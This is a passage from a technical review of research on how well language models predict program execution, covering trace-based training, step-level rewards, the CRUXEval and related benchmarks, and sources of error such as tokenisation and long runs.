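Before reinforcement learning, the model scored higher with traces (87.3%) than with language (83.3%). Reinforcement learning used contest programming, mathematics and software repair, and the model reasoned in language on these tasks. Its score rose by eleven points with language and hardly at all with traces. The comparison therefore reflects what the model practised as much as the difference between the two formats.

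### Answering debugger commands

Someone who wants to know one value does not need every state before it. Beck and colleagues trained models they call neural debuggers, which predict the result of a debugger command. `step_into` moves to the next line, entering any function that the current line calls, while `step_over` runs that function without stopping inside it. `step_return` jumps to the end of the current function, and `breakpoint` jumps to the next time a chosen line runs. For `continue`, which runs the rest of the program, the model predicts whether the program finishes normally, fails with an error or never stops.

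With a breakpoint on line 9 of `longest_run`, the model has to produce `cur` = 2 and `best` = 2 without writing any intermediate states.

The team built training data from the traces recorded for the Code World Model. They arranged each trace as a tree of function calls and chose random commands to move through it, so one trace can give many different examples. They then fine-tuned the Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of this data and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 150 billion.

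On CRUXEval, the larger model got 83.2% of outputs right in one jump to the line that returns the answer, within about five points of the original Code World Model's full trace. It got 77.9% when the command did not name the line. The original model got 58.1% when it jumped straight to the return value in its own trace format, and the small model got 57.7% with the breakpoint command. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped a larger share of the run. Most mistakes were in the values of variables, and the models predicted the next line reliably.

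Neural debuggers can also work backwards from a given state and suggest an input that would lead to it. Many inputs can lead to the same state (for example, many lists make `longest_run` return 2), so Beck and colleagues accepted any input that gave the right output. The larger model succeeded on 66.5% of CRUXEval functions. The team has not yet tested whether these abilities help to repair code.

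### Rewarding each correct step

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate recorded traces, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for generating good traces of its own. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it even when its steps are wrong. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that checks the steps.

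Their method, CodeThinker, has the model divide a program into blocks, reason about each one, and write down the variables after it. Training compares these with the recorded values. If *c*ₜ is 1 when block *t* is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *w*ₜ is a weight that is larger for more complex blocks, the reward for the steps is

2 × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₁*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …)

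One mistake makes every later term zero. The model gets another 2 points for a correct final answer, but only if every block was correct.

`longest_run` would have three blocks: line 2, the loop and line 9. Their weights depend on the number of independent paths through each block, and would be 1, 3 and 1 if they equal that number. A model that gets line 2 right and the loop wrong earns 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, whatever answer it gives, while a model that gets everything right earns 4. But the reward checks the loop's state only after the whole loop, so it never checks whether the model predicted that `cur` became 0 at step 8.

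Qin and colleagues built a set of 9,142 examples from 651 functions on the programming exercise site LeetCode. They used half for fine-tuning and half for reinforcement learning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 70.4% on three output prediction benchmarks, with one worked example in the prompt. It averaged 72.7% after fine-tuning and 82.6% after reinforcement learning. CodeReasoner, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, reached 79.2% with the same model, so checking the steps added about three points.

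The share of blocks the model completed before its first mistake rose from 14.6% to 55.1%. Its reasoning also grew from 693 to 1,118 tokens, which may account for some of the gain.

### Does it help with writing and fixing code?

Developers can usually run a program to learn its output, so training on traces would matter more to them if it also made models better at writing and repairing code. The Meta team tested this with four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The versions were trained on the same first 6 trillion tokens, but the next trillion differed. All four then went through similar fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

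| Data added | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on fixing 500 real problems reported in software repositories. Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but changed the repair score on SWE-bench Verified by the equivalent of one problem. The 3 million agent records, which contain commands, edits and the computer's responses, raised the repair score by 3.7 points.

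This is the cleanest test of the question, but the small models in it were never trained with reinforcement learning. Traces might still give that training a better starting point, as the team had hoped.

Three other teams also measured both kinds of ability. They used MBPP and HumanEval, another benchmark in which a model writes short functions from descriptions.

| Team and model size | What changed | Predicting execution | Writing code |
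|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 8 billion | traces as 10% of fine-tuning data | CRUXEval outputs 36.4% to 38.8% | HumanEval 56.7% to 58.5%, MBPP 52.2% to 53.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 3 billion | traces in the pretraining mix | CRUXEval outputs 38.5% to 40.8% | HumanEval 42.7% to 40.2%, MBPP 31.0% to 38.6% |
| Qin and colleagues, 7 billion | CodeThinker training | average of three benchmarks 70.4% to 82.6% | average of five benchmarks 72.2% to 72.4% |

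Gupta and colleagues compared training on two mixtures of 100 billion tokens, one with traces and one without. Adding traces raised the score on their own trace prediction test, which measures the overlap between the predicted and real trace out of 100, from 0.75 to 12.1. The effects on writing code varied a lot. On problems in Go, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 53.6% with traces, but a model trained only on ordinary code scored 74.7%. Differences this large suggest that the exact mixture matters more than the traces.

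Benefits for other kinds of reasoning were also uneven. Qin and colleagues found that CodeThinker raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.3 points without any mathematical training. The Meta team tested whether models could tell if a small program would ever stop. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, were both right 94% of the time.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suspected that the usual programming benchmarks depend little on tracking program state, and expected training on traces to help more with tasks such as debugging. But debugging also requires knowing what the program should do, which this training does not teach.

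### The disagreement over repair

Researchers did report gains in code repair from two methods in 2024. In NExT, the model reads a recorded trace of the faulty program, explains the fault and then proposes a fix. Ni and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-L to do this over ten rounds. In each round, they had the model write 32 attempts at each difficult training problem, kept those whose fix passed the tests, and fine-tuned the original model on them. On 1,468 faulty programs based on MBPP, the share the model fixed rose from 23.2% to 49.3%.

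Most of that gain did not come from the traces. When Ni and colleagues ran the same procedure without traces in either training or testing, the share fixed rose from 19.0% to 44.1%, a gain of 25.1 points compared with 26.1 with traces. Most of the five-point difference between the final scores existed before training, because the untrained model also did better when it could read a trace. When the model trained with traces was tested without them, it fixed 40.8%, fewer than the model trained without them.

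Traces mattered more on a second benchmark. The abstract of *NExT* reports a gain of 14.3 points, but the results table shows 10.3, from 32.2% to 42.5%. Without traces, the gain was 7.8 points. When the model proposed a fix without first writing an explanation, it reached 44.5% with traces and 31.4% with neither traces nor explanations. Traces may therefore help most when the model can't first work out the values in an explanation.

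The other method, SemCoder, by Ding and colleagues, trains a model on natural-language explanations of what each line does when it runs. Qin and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to compare it with their own method. SemCoder raised the model's average on the three output prediction benchmarks from 70.4% to 73.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested such claims using the same data and procedure for every trace format. They fine-tuned three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, first on bug-fixing examples with or without traces and then on other programming tasks. Of the five trace formats, only SemCoder's improved repair on all three models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. In seven of nine comparisons on writing code, the best model had trained without traces. They concluded that traces help little in fine-tuning.

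The results for writing code are somewhat more favourable to traces than that count suggests. Some of the winning models had received no fine-tuning, or none on bug-fixing examples. Compared only with the model trained on the same bug fixes without traces, SemCoder's format did better in eight of the nine cases, by up to 6.3 points. But the bug-fixing stage itself seems to have hurt performance. Llama 3.1 8B solved 73.7% of MBPP problems after training on code-writing examples alone, 59.1% when bug fixes without traces came first, and 61.9% when those bug fixes had traces in SemCoder's format. An effect of two or three points from traces is hard to interpret when adding the bug-fixing stage can lower the score by more than fourteen.

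Wang and colleagues also gave models traces while they solved problems. In 36 of 56 comparisons, this did no better than showing them only the results of running the code. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests the test had only 26 problems, too few to detect small differences.

Model size, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation, may explain some of the disagreement, but not the results for output prediction, because they and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues both used Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned versions correctly predicted between 52.8% and 58.0% of CRUXEval outputs when the training data included traces, and 54.0% when it didn't. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' Execution Tuning reached 78.7%. The main difference is the task. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained the model to write traces and let it write one before answering, while Wang and colleagues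 attached traces to examples of bug fixes.

For repair, the choice of comparison explains more of the difference between the results. The main gain reported for NExT is that of a trained model over an untrained one, while Wang and colleagues compare two trained models. When two trained models are compared for NExT as well, training with traces adds about one point on the first NExT benchmark and two and a half on the second, close to the 0.3 to 1.4 points that Wang and colleagues found for SemCoder's format. The training data may account for some of the remaining difference. Ni and colleagues kept only explanations that had led to a working fix, so their model learned which values in a trace were worth mentioning. An automatically converted trace contains every value, including those unrelated to the fault.

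## How well models predict outputs and intermediate values

Most of the training studies measured progress on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions that a language model wrote. Each function is 3 to 13 lines long and comes with one input and the output it produces. In output prediction, the model sees the function and an unfinished assertion, such as `assert f(17) == ??`, and must fill in the value. In input prediction, it sees the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. According to Qin and colleagues, the benchmark includes only functions that an undergraduate programmer could work out mentally.

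### How CRUXEval reached its ceiling

Chen and colleagues tested older models with about 7 billion parameters on 200 of these functions, asking for an immediate answer. Llama 2 got 17.5% right, Code Llama 36.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 45.5%. GPT-4 later led the public ranking with 82%, and the Code World Model reached 94.3% in 2025 by reasoning in ordinary language.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested models released in the second half of 2025 on 684 of CRUXEval's functions. GPT-5 Nano got 96.8% of outputs right, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 99.1%, or about six mistakes each. CRUXEval can hardly distinguish between models this accurate.

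These programs are simple, so a score near 100% on them is weak evidence that a model would do well on others. They call no outside libraries and average only 2.4 independent paths through the code. The programs and their answers are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

Testing a model on one input per function also gives weak evidence. A model that overlooked line 7 of `longest_run` and always gave the true length of the longest run would be right on [1,1,1], on [1,1,2] and on 16 of the 32 five-element lists counted earlier. Whether it passed the test would depend on which list the benchmark used.

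Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent can get any output or intermediate value by running the program, so asking for these values doesn't test whether it can predict them. They still consider CRUXEval useful for models without tools. For agents, they built puzzles from programs with missing variables, constants and operators. The agent must fill the gaps so that the program follows a given path and returns a given value, and it can't run the program until it has done so.

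Li, Sun and colleagues gave five models 300 of these puzzles, letting them use any tools and a checker that reported which constraint a solution broke. The models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best model solved 54% of the large ones. These scores measure the whole agent, including its ability to write search programs, so they can't replace a test of the model's own predictions.

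### New inputs for the same functions

Spiess and colleagues tested whether the high scores held after small changes to the inputs or the code. They altered each CRUXEval input automatically, ran the function to get the true output, and kept ten new inputs per function. In a separate test, they kept the original inputs and changed the code without changing what it does, either by renaming variables or by rewriting it with `for` loops turned into `while` loops, branches swapped or lines added that never run.

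| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Renamed variables | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 66.1% | 57.9% |

The fourth column gives the share of functions for which the model got all ten new inputs right. With 79.6% accuracy, GPT-5.2 would get all ten right for only about 10% of functions if its mistakes were spread evenly. It did so for 56.1%, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain functions.

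New inputs barely reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, and reduced that of the open models by at most three points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell much more, but the new inputs may not be the cause. It scored 76.2% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs and changed only the prompt, which also told it to track types and consider exceptions. Its accuracy was between 75% and 80% under every change.

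GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark's exact text, which would produce this behaviour, but the experiment can't confirm it. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano generalises better because it is a compressed version of a larger model. Differences in reasoning time could also explain Nano's better results, because they ran all three commercial models with the providers' default settings.

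Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of the altered inputs that crashed the function. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a function compares each element of a list with 0 and the list contains an empty string. Python can't compare text with a number in this way, so it raises a `TypeError`, but a small model predicted that the function would finish normally.

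CRUXEval's usual prompt asks for a value and never mentions exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception for 14.8% of inputs that raise one, Gemini 3 Pro for 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano for 72.0%. After Spiess and colleagues added one instruction and one example about exceptions, the scores rose to 80.6%, 98.2% and 88.5%, respectively. Most of the original failures were therefore due to the prompt, and a developer who asks only "what does this return?" could run into the same problem.

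### Longer runs and values along the way

In October 2026, a team from the company Intent Computing and two American universities published *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the benchmark mentioned earlier for its loop of 1,002 iterations. It contains 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most cases use solutions to hard programming contest problems, 30 use textbook algorithms, and 30 run a single library routine on different inputs.

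Each case has a program, two inputs and a chosen loop. The contest program labelled `abc310_e`, shortened here and with new variable names, shows how the tasks work:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The program reads a string of 0s and 1s and combines the digits of every substring from left to right with NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It prints how many substrings end up as 1. For the string 00110, `ones` takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 9. Models face four tasks on this program:

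| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 00110 | 9 |
| Final output, longer run | 01 repeated 501 times | 251,502 |
| Values inside the loop | same long input, after 501 iterations | `total` = 63,250 and `ones` = 500 |
| Values after the loop | same long input, after all 1,002 iterations | `total` = 251,502 and `ones` = 2 |

A model could get the longer answer without following 1,002 iterations. On this input, every 1 adds 2 to the total, while the 0s add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, so the total is 1,002 + 250,500 = 251,502. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how the model reached it.

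The team tested four models without tools, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for seven settings in total. GPT-5.6 Sol has no "off" setting in this test, so the team used the lowest reasoning level OpenAI offers. The table shows the share of completed responses that were correct. Of 11,200 requests, 49 got no response, and counting those as wrong barely changes the scores.

| Model | Reasoning | Final output, shorter run | Final output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
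|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

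Reasoning made the largest difference, between 33 and 55 points overall. The prompt asked for only the answer, so a model with reasoning off had little or no room for intermediate steps. The settings with reasoning off are therefore close to the direct prediction described earlier. With reasoning on, four models scored between 82% and 93% on the shorter runs, but their scores on values inside the loop ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%.

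OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so even the best scores here come from an older OpenAI model. GPT-6 Sol still had trouble with long inputs in the StateBench experiments described earlier.

The team also compared each model's answers on shorter and longer runs of the same program. Of 2,397 such pairs in Python, the model was right only on the shorter run in 528 and only on the longer run in 147. Settings with reasoning on accounted for 339 of the 528 and 26 of the 147. The remaining settings had 189 and 121, a much more even split, because those models were often wrong on both runs.

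The team warns that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a run's length on errors. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. In the two tasks about values, the model must also read extra code that marks the stopping point and report several values in a set format. After allowing for the model, the type of task and the source of the program, the team estimated that the odds of an error rose by about 5% when the length of a run doubled, with a margin of error from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase.

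Other features of the test limit what the scores mean. The team kept one answer per question, so it couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts. About 11% of the completed responses broke the required format, and most of those were also wrong. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on broke it most often, in about a quarter of their responses. Some of these responses may have run out of space before reaching an answer, but the team had no records to check this.

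In an additional experiment, the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct loop invariant or similar rule for each of 12 hard programs and asked for the final output. With three attempts per program, it got 24 of 36 answers right without the rule and 26 with it. When the model also had to write an explanation, it got 24 right either way. In some explanations, it stated the rule correctly but then made arithmetic mistakes or miscopied the input. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the rule.

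### A library routine that almost no model could predict

The 30 cases from one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, were by far the hardest. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the 120 tasks, but none of the 60 about intermediate values. The other six settings solved no tasks.

This result shows that models that do well on contest programs can get nearly every answer wrong on code that ordinary software uses. But it comes from one routine, and with so few correct answers to compare, it can't show which feature of the code causes the errors.

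Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of library code in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*. Their benchmark, RE2-Bench, combines problems from existing tests with methods from popular Python projects. Methods in real projects often take complicated objects as inputs. For example, a method from Django, a framework for building websites, receives an object with seven properties that describes a form field. Liu and colleagues wrote such objects out as text and told the model which properties to fill in.

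They then measured each problem in nine ways, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables, and sorted the problems into a simpler and a more complex group. No problem from CRUXEval or the other existing tests they drew on landed in the complex group. They evaluated ten model settings on 250 problems from each group:

| Task | Simpler problems | More complex problems |
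|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Predict the input | 65.6% | 28.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 99.1% on CRUXEval with default settings, correctly predicted 42.0% of the complex outputs with a low level of reasoning. Most of the wrong predictions were not close to correct. When Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct property of an output, the average on complex problems rose only from 36.1% to 40.2%. For input prediction, partial credit raised the score from 28.2% to 60.8%.

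Turning reasoning on or up added only about five points here, far less than in the 400-case benchmark. This is likely because Liu and colleagues asked every model to work step by step and showed it an example, so even the models with reasoning off could write down intermediate values.

The nine measures rise together in real code, so the gap between the groups shows that complex code is harder to predict but does not separate the effects of nesting, libraries and objects.

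### Questions about single statements

A wrong output prediction doesn't show where the model made its mistake, so Roy, Chen and colleagues (*CodeSense*, 2025) asked about smaller pieces of code from 744 Python, C and Java projects. They ran the projects' tests, recorded the values, and asked models for the result of one statement, the number of times a loop runs, a variable's value after a loop, or whether a branch runs.

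No model tested got more than half of single Python statements right, and the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about 20% of three-statement blocks right. Arithmetic and calls to library functions were the hardest statements. Models predicted the number of loop iterations more easily than the values after the loop, probably because a line such as `for i in range(100)` states the count. The models are now old, so these scores don't describe current ones, but the order of difficulty is informative.

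Yes-or-no questions about branches were easier still, partly because guessing gets half of them right, though some of the open models scored below half. Roy and colleagues also found that models did better when they only had to name a range for a value, provided the prompt included worked examples. An approximate value is sometimes enough, for example when a tester only needs an input large enough to trigger a condition.

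### Right outputs with wrong values behind them

A model can also predict the right output from wrong intermediate values. For example, a model that misreads line 7 of `longest_run` as a reset to 1 would still answer correctly on [1,1,2], and only a question about the value of `cur` would reveal the mistake.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, tested whether models could predict outputs and intermediate values for 60 programming problems. For each problem they collected about four correct programs written by different language models. A model passed the output test for a problem only if it correctly predicted every output of every program. With help from language models, they also wrote 243 questions about values inside loops and branches, and took the correct answers from recorded traces.

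When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 84.6% on the strict output test and 19.0% on the questions about intermediate values. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 64.9% on the intermediate-value questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right output without following the execution correctly.

Their result fits the 400-case benchmark, where values inside and after a loop were also harder to predict than final outputs. But Gao and colleagues deliberately asked about difficult points in the run, such as the end of a nested loop. Even a person who understood the program might find those questions harder than predicting the final output. The gap therefore shows that an output score overstates how well a model predicts intermediate values, but not that the model guessed the output.

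Another weakness was that accuracy depended on which model had written the program. Models usually predicted outputs best for code written by a model from their own family, and second best for code from OpenAI's models. All versions of a program compute the same result, so the difference must come from how the code looks or the steps it takes.

### Changing the input to reach a chosen branch

Someone testing `longest_run` needs to know that [1,1,1] never reaches line 7 and that changing the last element to 2 does. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, turned this into a pair of tasks. The model first lists the lines that run for a given input. It then changes the input so that the program enters a branch that didn't run before. Their benchmark, DexBench, has 445 such pairs from three sources of increasing difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, with these scores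 on a single attempt:

| Source of programs | Exact list of lines | Reached the branch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |

On the hardest programs, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the branch far more often than it listed the lines correctly. One wrong line makes the whole list wrong, but reaching a branch may require understanding only one condition. A model can also reach the branch by luck or by a rule of thumb. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters never produced a correct list but reached the branch in 21% of HumanEval cases.

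Hasanov and colleagues therefore count a pair as solved only if the model succeeds at both tasks. Their test comes closer to what a tester does than output prediction does, but it covers only the first of Voas's conditions for a failure, namely that the program executes the fault.

### Stated rules and learned habits

A model can correctly predict what ordinary Python code does because it applies the language's rules or because it has seen similar code. Researchers can change the rules to separate these two explanations. An earlier benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gave models the formal rules of a small language resembling C and asked for final values, the rules applied at each step, and complete traces. Models struggled with all three tasks, but the tasks involve many steps, so a model that understood the rules could still fail by losing track partway through.

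In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models for a much shorter answer. Given a programming language's rules and a program, the model predicts whether the program runs successfully or, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, with errors such as division by zero or a `break` outside a loop.

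They then changed the language in two ways. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. In the other, new symbols replaced the familiar ones. The rules in the prompt described the changed language each time. The table shows the results for the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, with one of the two styles of rules they tried:

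| Programs | Median length | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated by a model | 106 lines | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Generated at random | 786 lines | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On the short programs, this model handled new symbols almost perfectly but scored 22 points lower when familiar symbols changed meaning, which suggests that it relied on their usual meanings. In the swapped language, `3045 * 0` divides by zero and stops the program, but a model that treats `*` as multiplication would miss the error. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell in this version.

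Across all the models, the median loss on short programs was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 points with new symbols. Models have no habits to overcome with symbols they have never seen used this way, so habit can't explain the whole loss. Most of the models must also have had trouble applying unfamiliar rules.

A model that correctly rejected a program but cited a neighbouring rule got no credit. Some errors were of this kind, such as citing the rule for `break` when the program had a misplaced `continue`. More often, on both the short and the translated programs, the strongest model declared a faulty program valid. Marinov and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the larger commercial models would follow the changed rules.

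## Why simulated runs go wrong

Marinov and colleagues changed a language's rules to find out why predictions failed. Other researchers have kept the rules and varied one feature of the program at a time, such as the type of data or the length of the run. Much of this work uses the Code World Model, which writes out every step, so researchers can find the line where a simulated run first differs from the real one.

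### Strings and tokens

In *Debugging code world models*, Babak Rahmani had the model write a full trace for each of CRUXEval's 800 functions. It got 85.0% of the outputs right and 14.2% wrong, and ran out of space on 0.8%. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the benchmark's outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, so the error rate was about 22% for strings and 7% for other outputs.

Functions that return strings may also differ in other ways, so Rahmani built programs that only pass a value through a chain of functions. One program puts hyphens between the letters of `qgjucy` and then twice applies a function that alternates lower and upper case. The result is `q-g-j-u-c-y`, because the hyphens leave every letter in a lower-case position.

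He first tested the model on 25 string functions, with ten inputs each, and kept the 15 functions that it got right at least 90% of the time. Its average accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%. The table compares the model's scores on 100 chains of each length with the scores it would get if each call had an independent 95.3% chance of being right.

| Functions in the chain | Measured | Expected from 95.3% per call |
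|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Selection explains part of the gap, because choosing the best functions after only ten tries each overestimates their accuracy. But the calls also seem to get harder along the chain, as later functions receive whatever odd strings the earlier ones produced. A score of 75% on two calls works out to 87% accuracy per call, while 25% on five calls works out to 76%.

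The model got all 70 chains of five functions right on seven other types of data, including numbers, lists and single characters. But there were only ten chains per type, and a model with 75% accuracy on a type would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The functions were also easier. Some doubled a number, added 1 to a set or returned their input unchanged, whereas many string functions had to process every character. So the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of strings from the effect of doing more work per call.

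Rahmani's explanation is the way models read text. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, merges characters that often occur together, and the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on their neighbours. One CRUXEval function splits `a-.-.b` wherever the separator `-.` occurs. The tokeniser handles the two strings like this:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` |
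| `a-.-.b` | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` |

The separator occurs twice in the longer string, but never as its own token. To find it, the model has to work out which characters each token contains and join the end of one token to the start of the next. Python returns `['a', '', 'b']`, but the model predicted `['a', '-', 'b']`.

Other evidence on the effect of tokens is mixed. *TokDrift* (2025) tested nine code models on fixing, summarising and translating programs. Rewriting the code so that it split into different tokens but behaved the same affected the results of every model, including the larger ones. In *CharBench* (2025), which tested character-level tasks in English, accuracy at counting a character depended strongly on how often it occurred and less on the tokens.

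Rahmani also rewrote the programs the model had got wrong, splitting nested expressions into separate assignments and replacing some string methods with loops that check one character at a time. Rewriting them raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but scores on string chains rose by only three to five points. Because he retried only the failures, some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

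Character loops can't help a model that is wrong about what a method does. Hasanov and colleagues read models' reasoning on failed DexBench problems and found that one model suggested an invalid input because it misunderstood Python's `splitlines()`. In another failure, the trace was largely correct but the model miscounted characters.

### Losing the place in the code

Rahmani used permutation tracking, the task from the theory of fixed-depth transformers, to study long runs without strings. Each program gives five variables starting values and then reassigns all of them on every line, for example `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The Code World Model copies each line of the program in turn and writes the state after it.

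Its accuracy fell as the programs grew and collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most failures began when the model wrote down the wrong line. In a shorter example with three variables, the state was `a` = 6, `b` = 8, `c` = 6:

| | Next line | State after it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `a, b, c = b, a, c` | 8, 6, 6 |
| Model | `a, b, c = c, a, b` | 6, 6, 8 |

The model's state is correct for the line it wrote, but the program would not have run that line next. Every later state then starts from the wrong values.

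Rahmani next supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to work out the state. Accuracy was now 90% at 128 lines. If a mistake in one state carries into the next, reaching 90% requires about 99.9% accuracy per update. The two experiments differed only in whether the model had to choose the next line, so choosing that line must have caused most of the original failures.

These programs have no loops or branches, so the next line is always the one below. They are probably hard to simulate because their lines look alike. Five variables allow only 120 different reassignments, so a program of 128 lines must repeat some, and a random program of 64 lines almost certainly does. A model that finds its place by searching for the line it has just written may find several copies, each with a different line after it.

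Ordinary code rarely has this problem. The models fine-tuned by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues predicted the next line more reliably than the values of variables.

The 90% result also depends on the full state appearing in the text after every line. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), who created the benchmark, trained models on similar programs in which `print` statements revealed values only occasionally. A small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, quickly lost accuracy as the gaps between these statements grew, even when each line swapped only two variables. When each line rearranged all five, it failed whenever there was a gap. A recurrent network with 280 million parameters learned the task and kept working on longer programs with wider gaps, but a transformer of the same size did not. The 90% result therefore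 doesn't show that a transformer can track values it hasn't written down.

GPT-5 also got worse on longer programs, but Rahmani asked it only for the final values and didn't tell it which lines to execute, so its errors could come from choosing the wrong lines, updating values incorrectly, or both.

There is some evidence that other models have trouble choosing between similar instructions. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models a list of rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk" and a series of actions to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still right every time after 50 steps when the 80 rules covered 40 states and two actions, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they covered two states and 40 actions. Remembering the current state should be easier when there are only two, so Samiei and colleagues concluded that the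 model had trouble finding the right rule among the 40 for each state. Their explanation assumes that the model looks up the state first, since looking up the action first would leave only two rules to choose from.

They also found that smaller Qwen models became less accurate at single steps later in a run, even when each step was judged from the model's own mistaken state. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, whereas the simple formula for long traces assumes that errors are independent.

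### Running out of tokens

A simulated run can also fail because it is too long to write down. Rahmani limited each trace to about 8,000 tokens. On HumanEval, 4.1% of the traces hit the limit and 4.5% ended in a wrong answer, so nearly half of the failures came from running out of space.

Short functions can reach the limit on modest inputs. Two nested loops that examine every substring of a 30-character string run the inner loop 465 times, or about 930 steps. At 20 tokens per step, the trace takes about 18,600 tokens. At the same rate, `longest_run` would exceed 8,000 tokens on a list of just over 100 elements. Replacing string methods with character loops makes traces longer, because each character adds steps.

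Some traces run out of space because of an earlier mistake. One CRUXEval function contains this loop:

```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

Rahmani lists this example as an infinite loop caused by a growing list. But `numbers[index:]` makes a copy, so inserting elements into `numbers` doesn't lengthen the loop, and the function returns `[-2, 4, -4]`. The model's simulated run continued until it reached the token limit, probably because the model treated the copy as the growing list. A larger limit would not have corrected this.

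A model in a reasoning mode can also use its entire output budget on reasoning and leave no tokens for the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) calls such a response an overflow. The study covers models that write code, but a model predicting a program's output has the same kind of budget.

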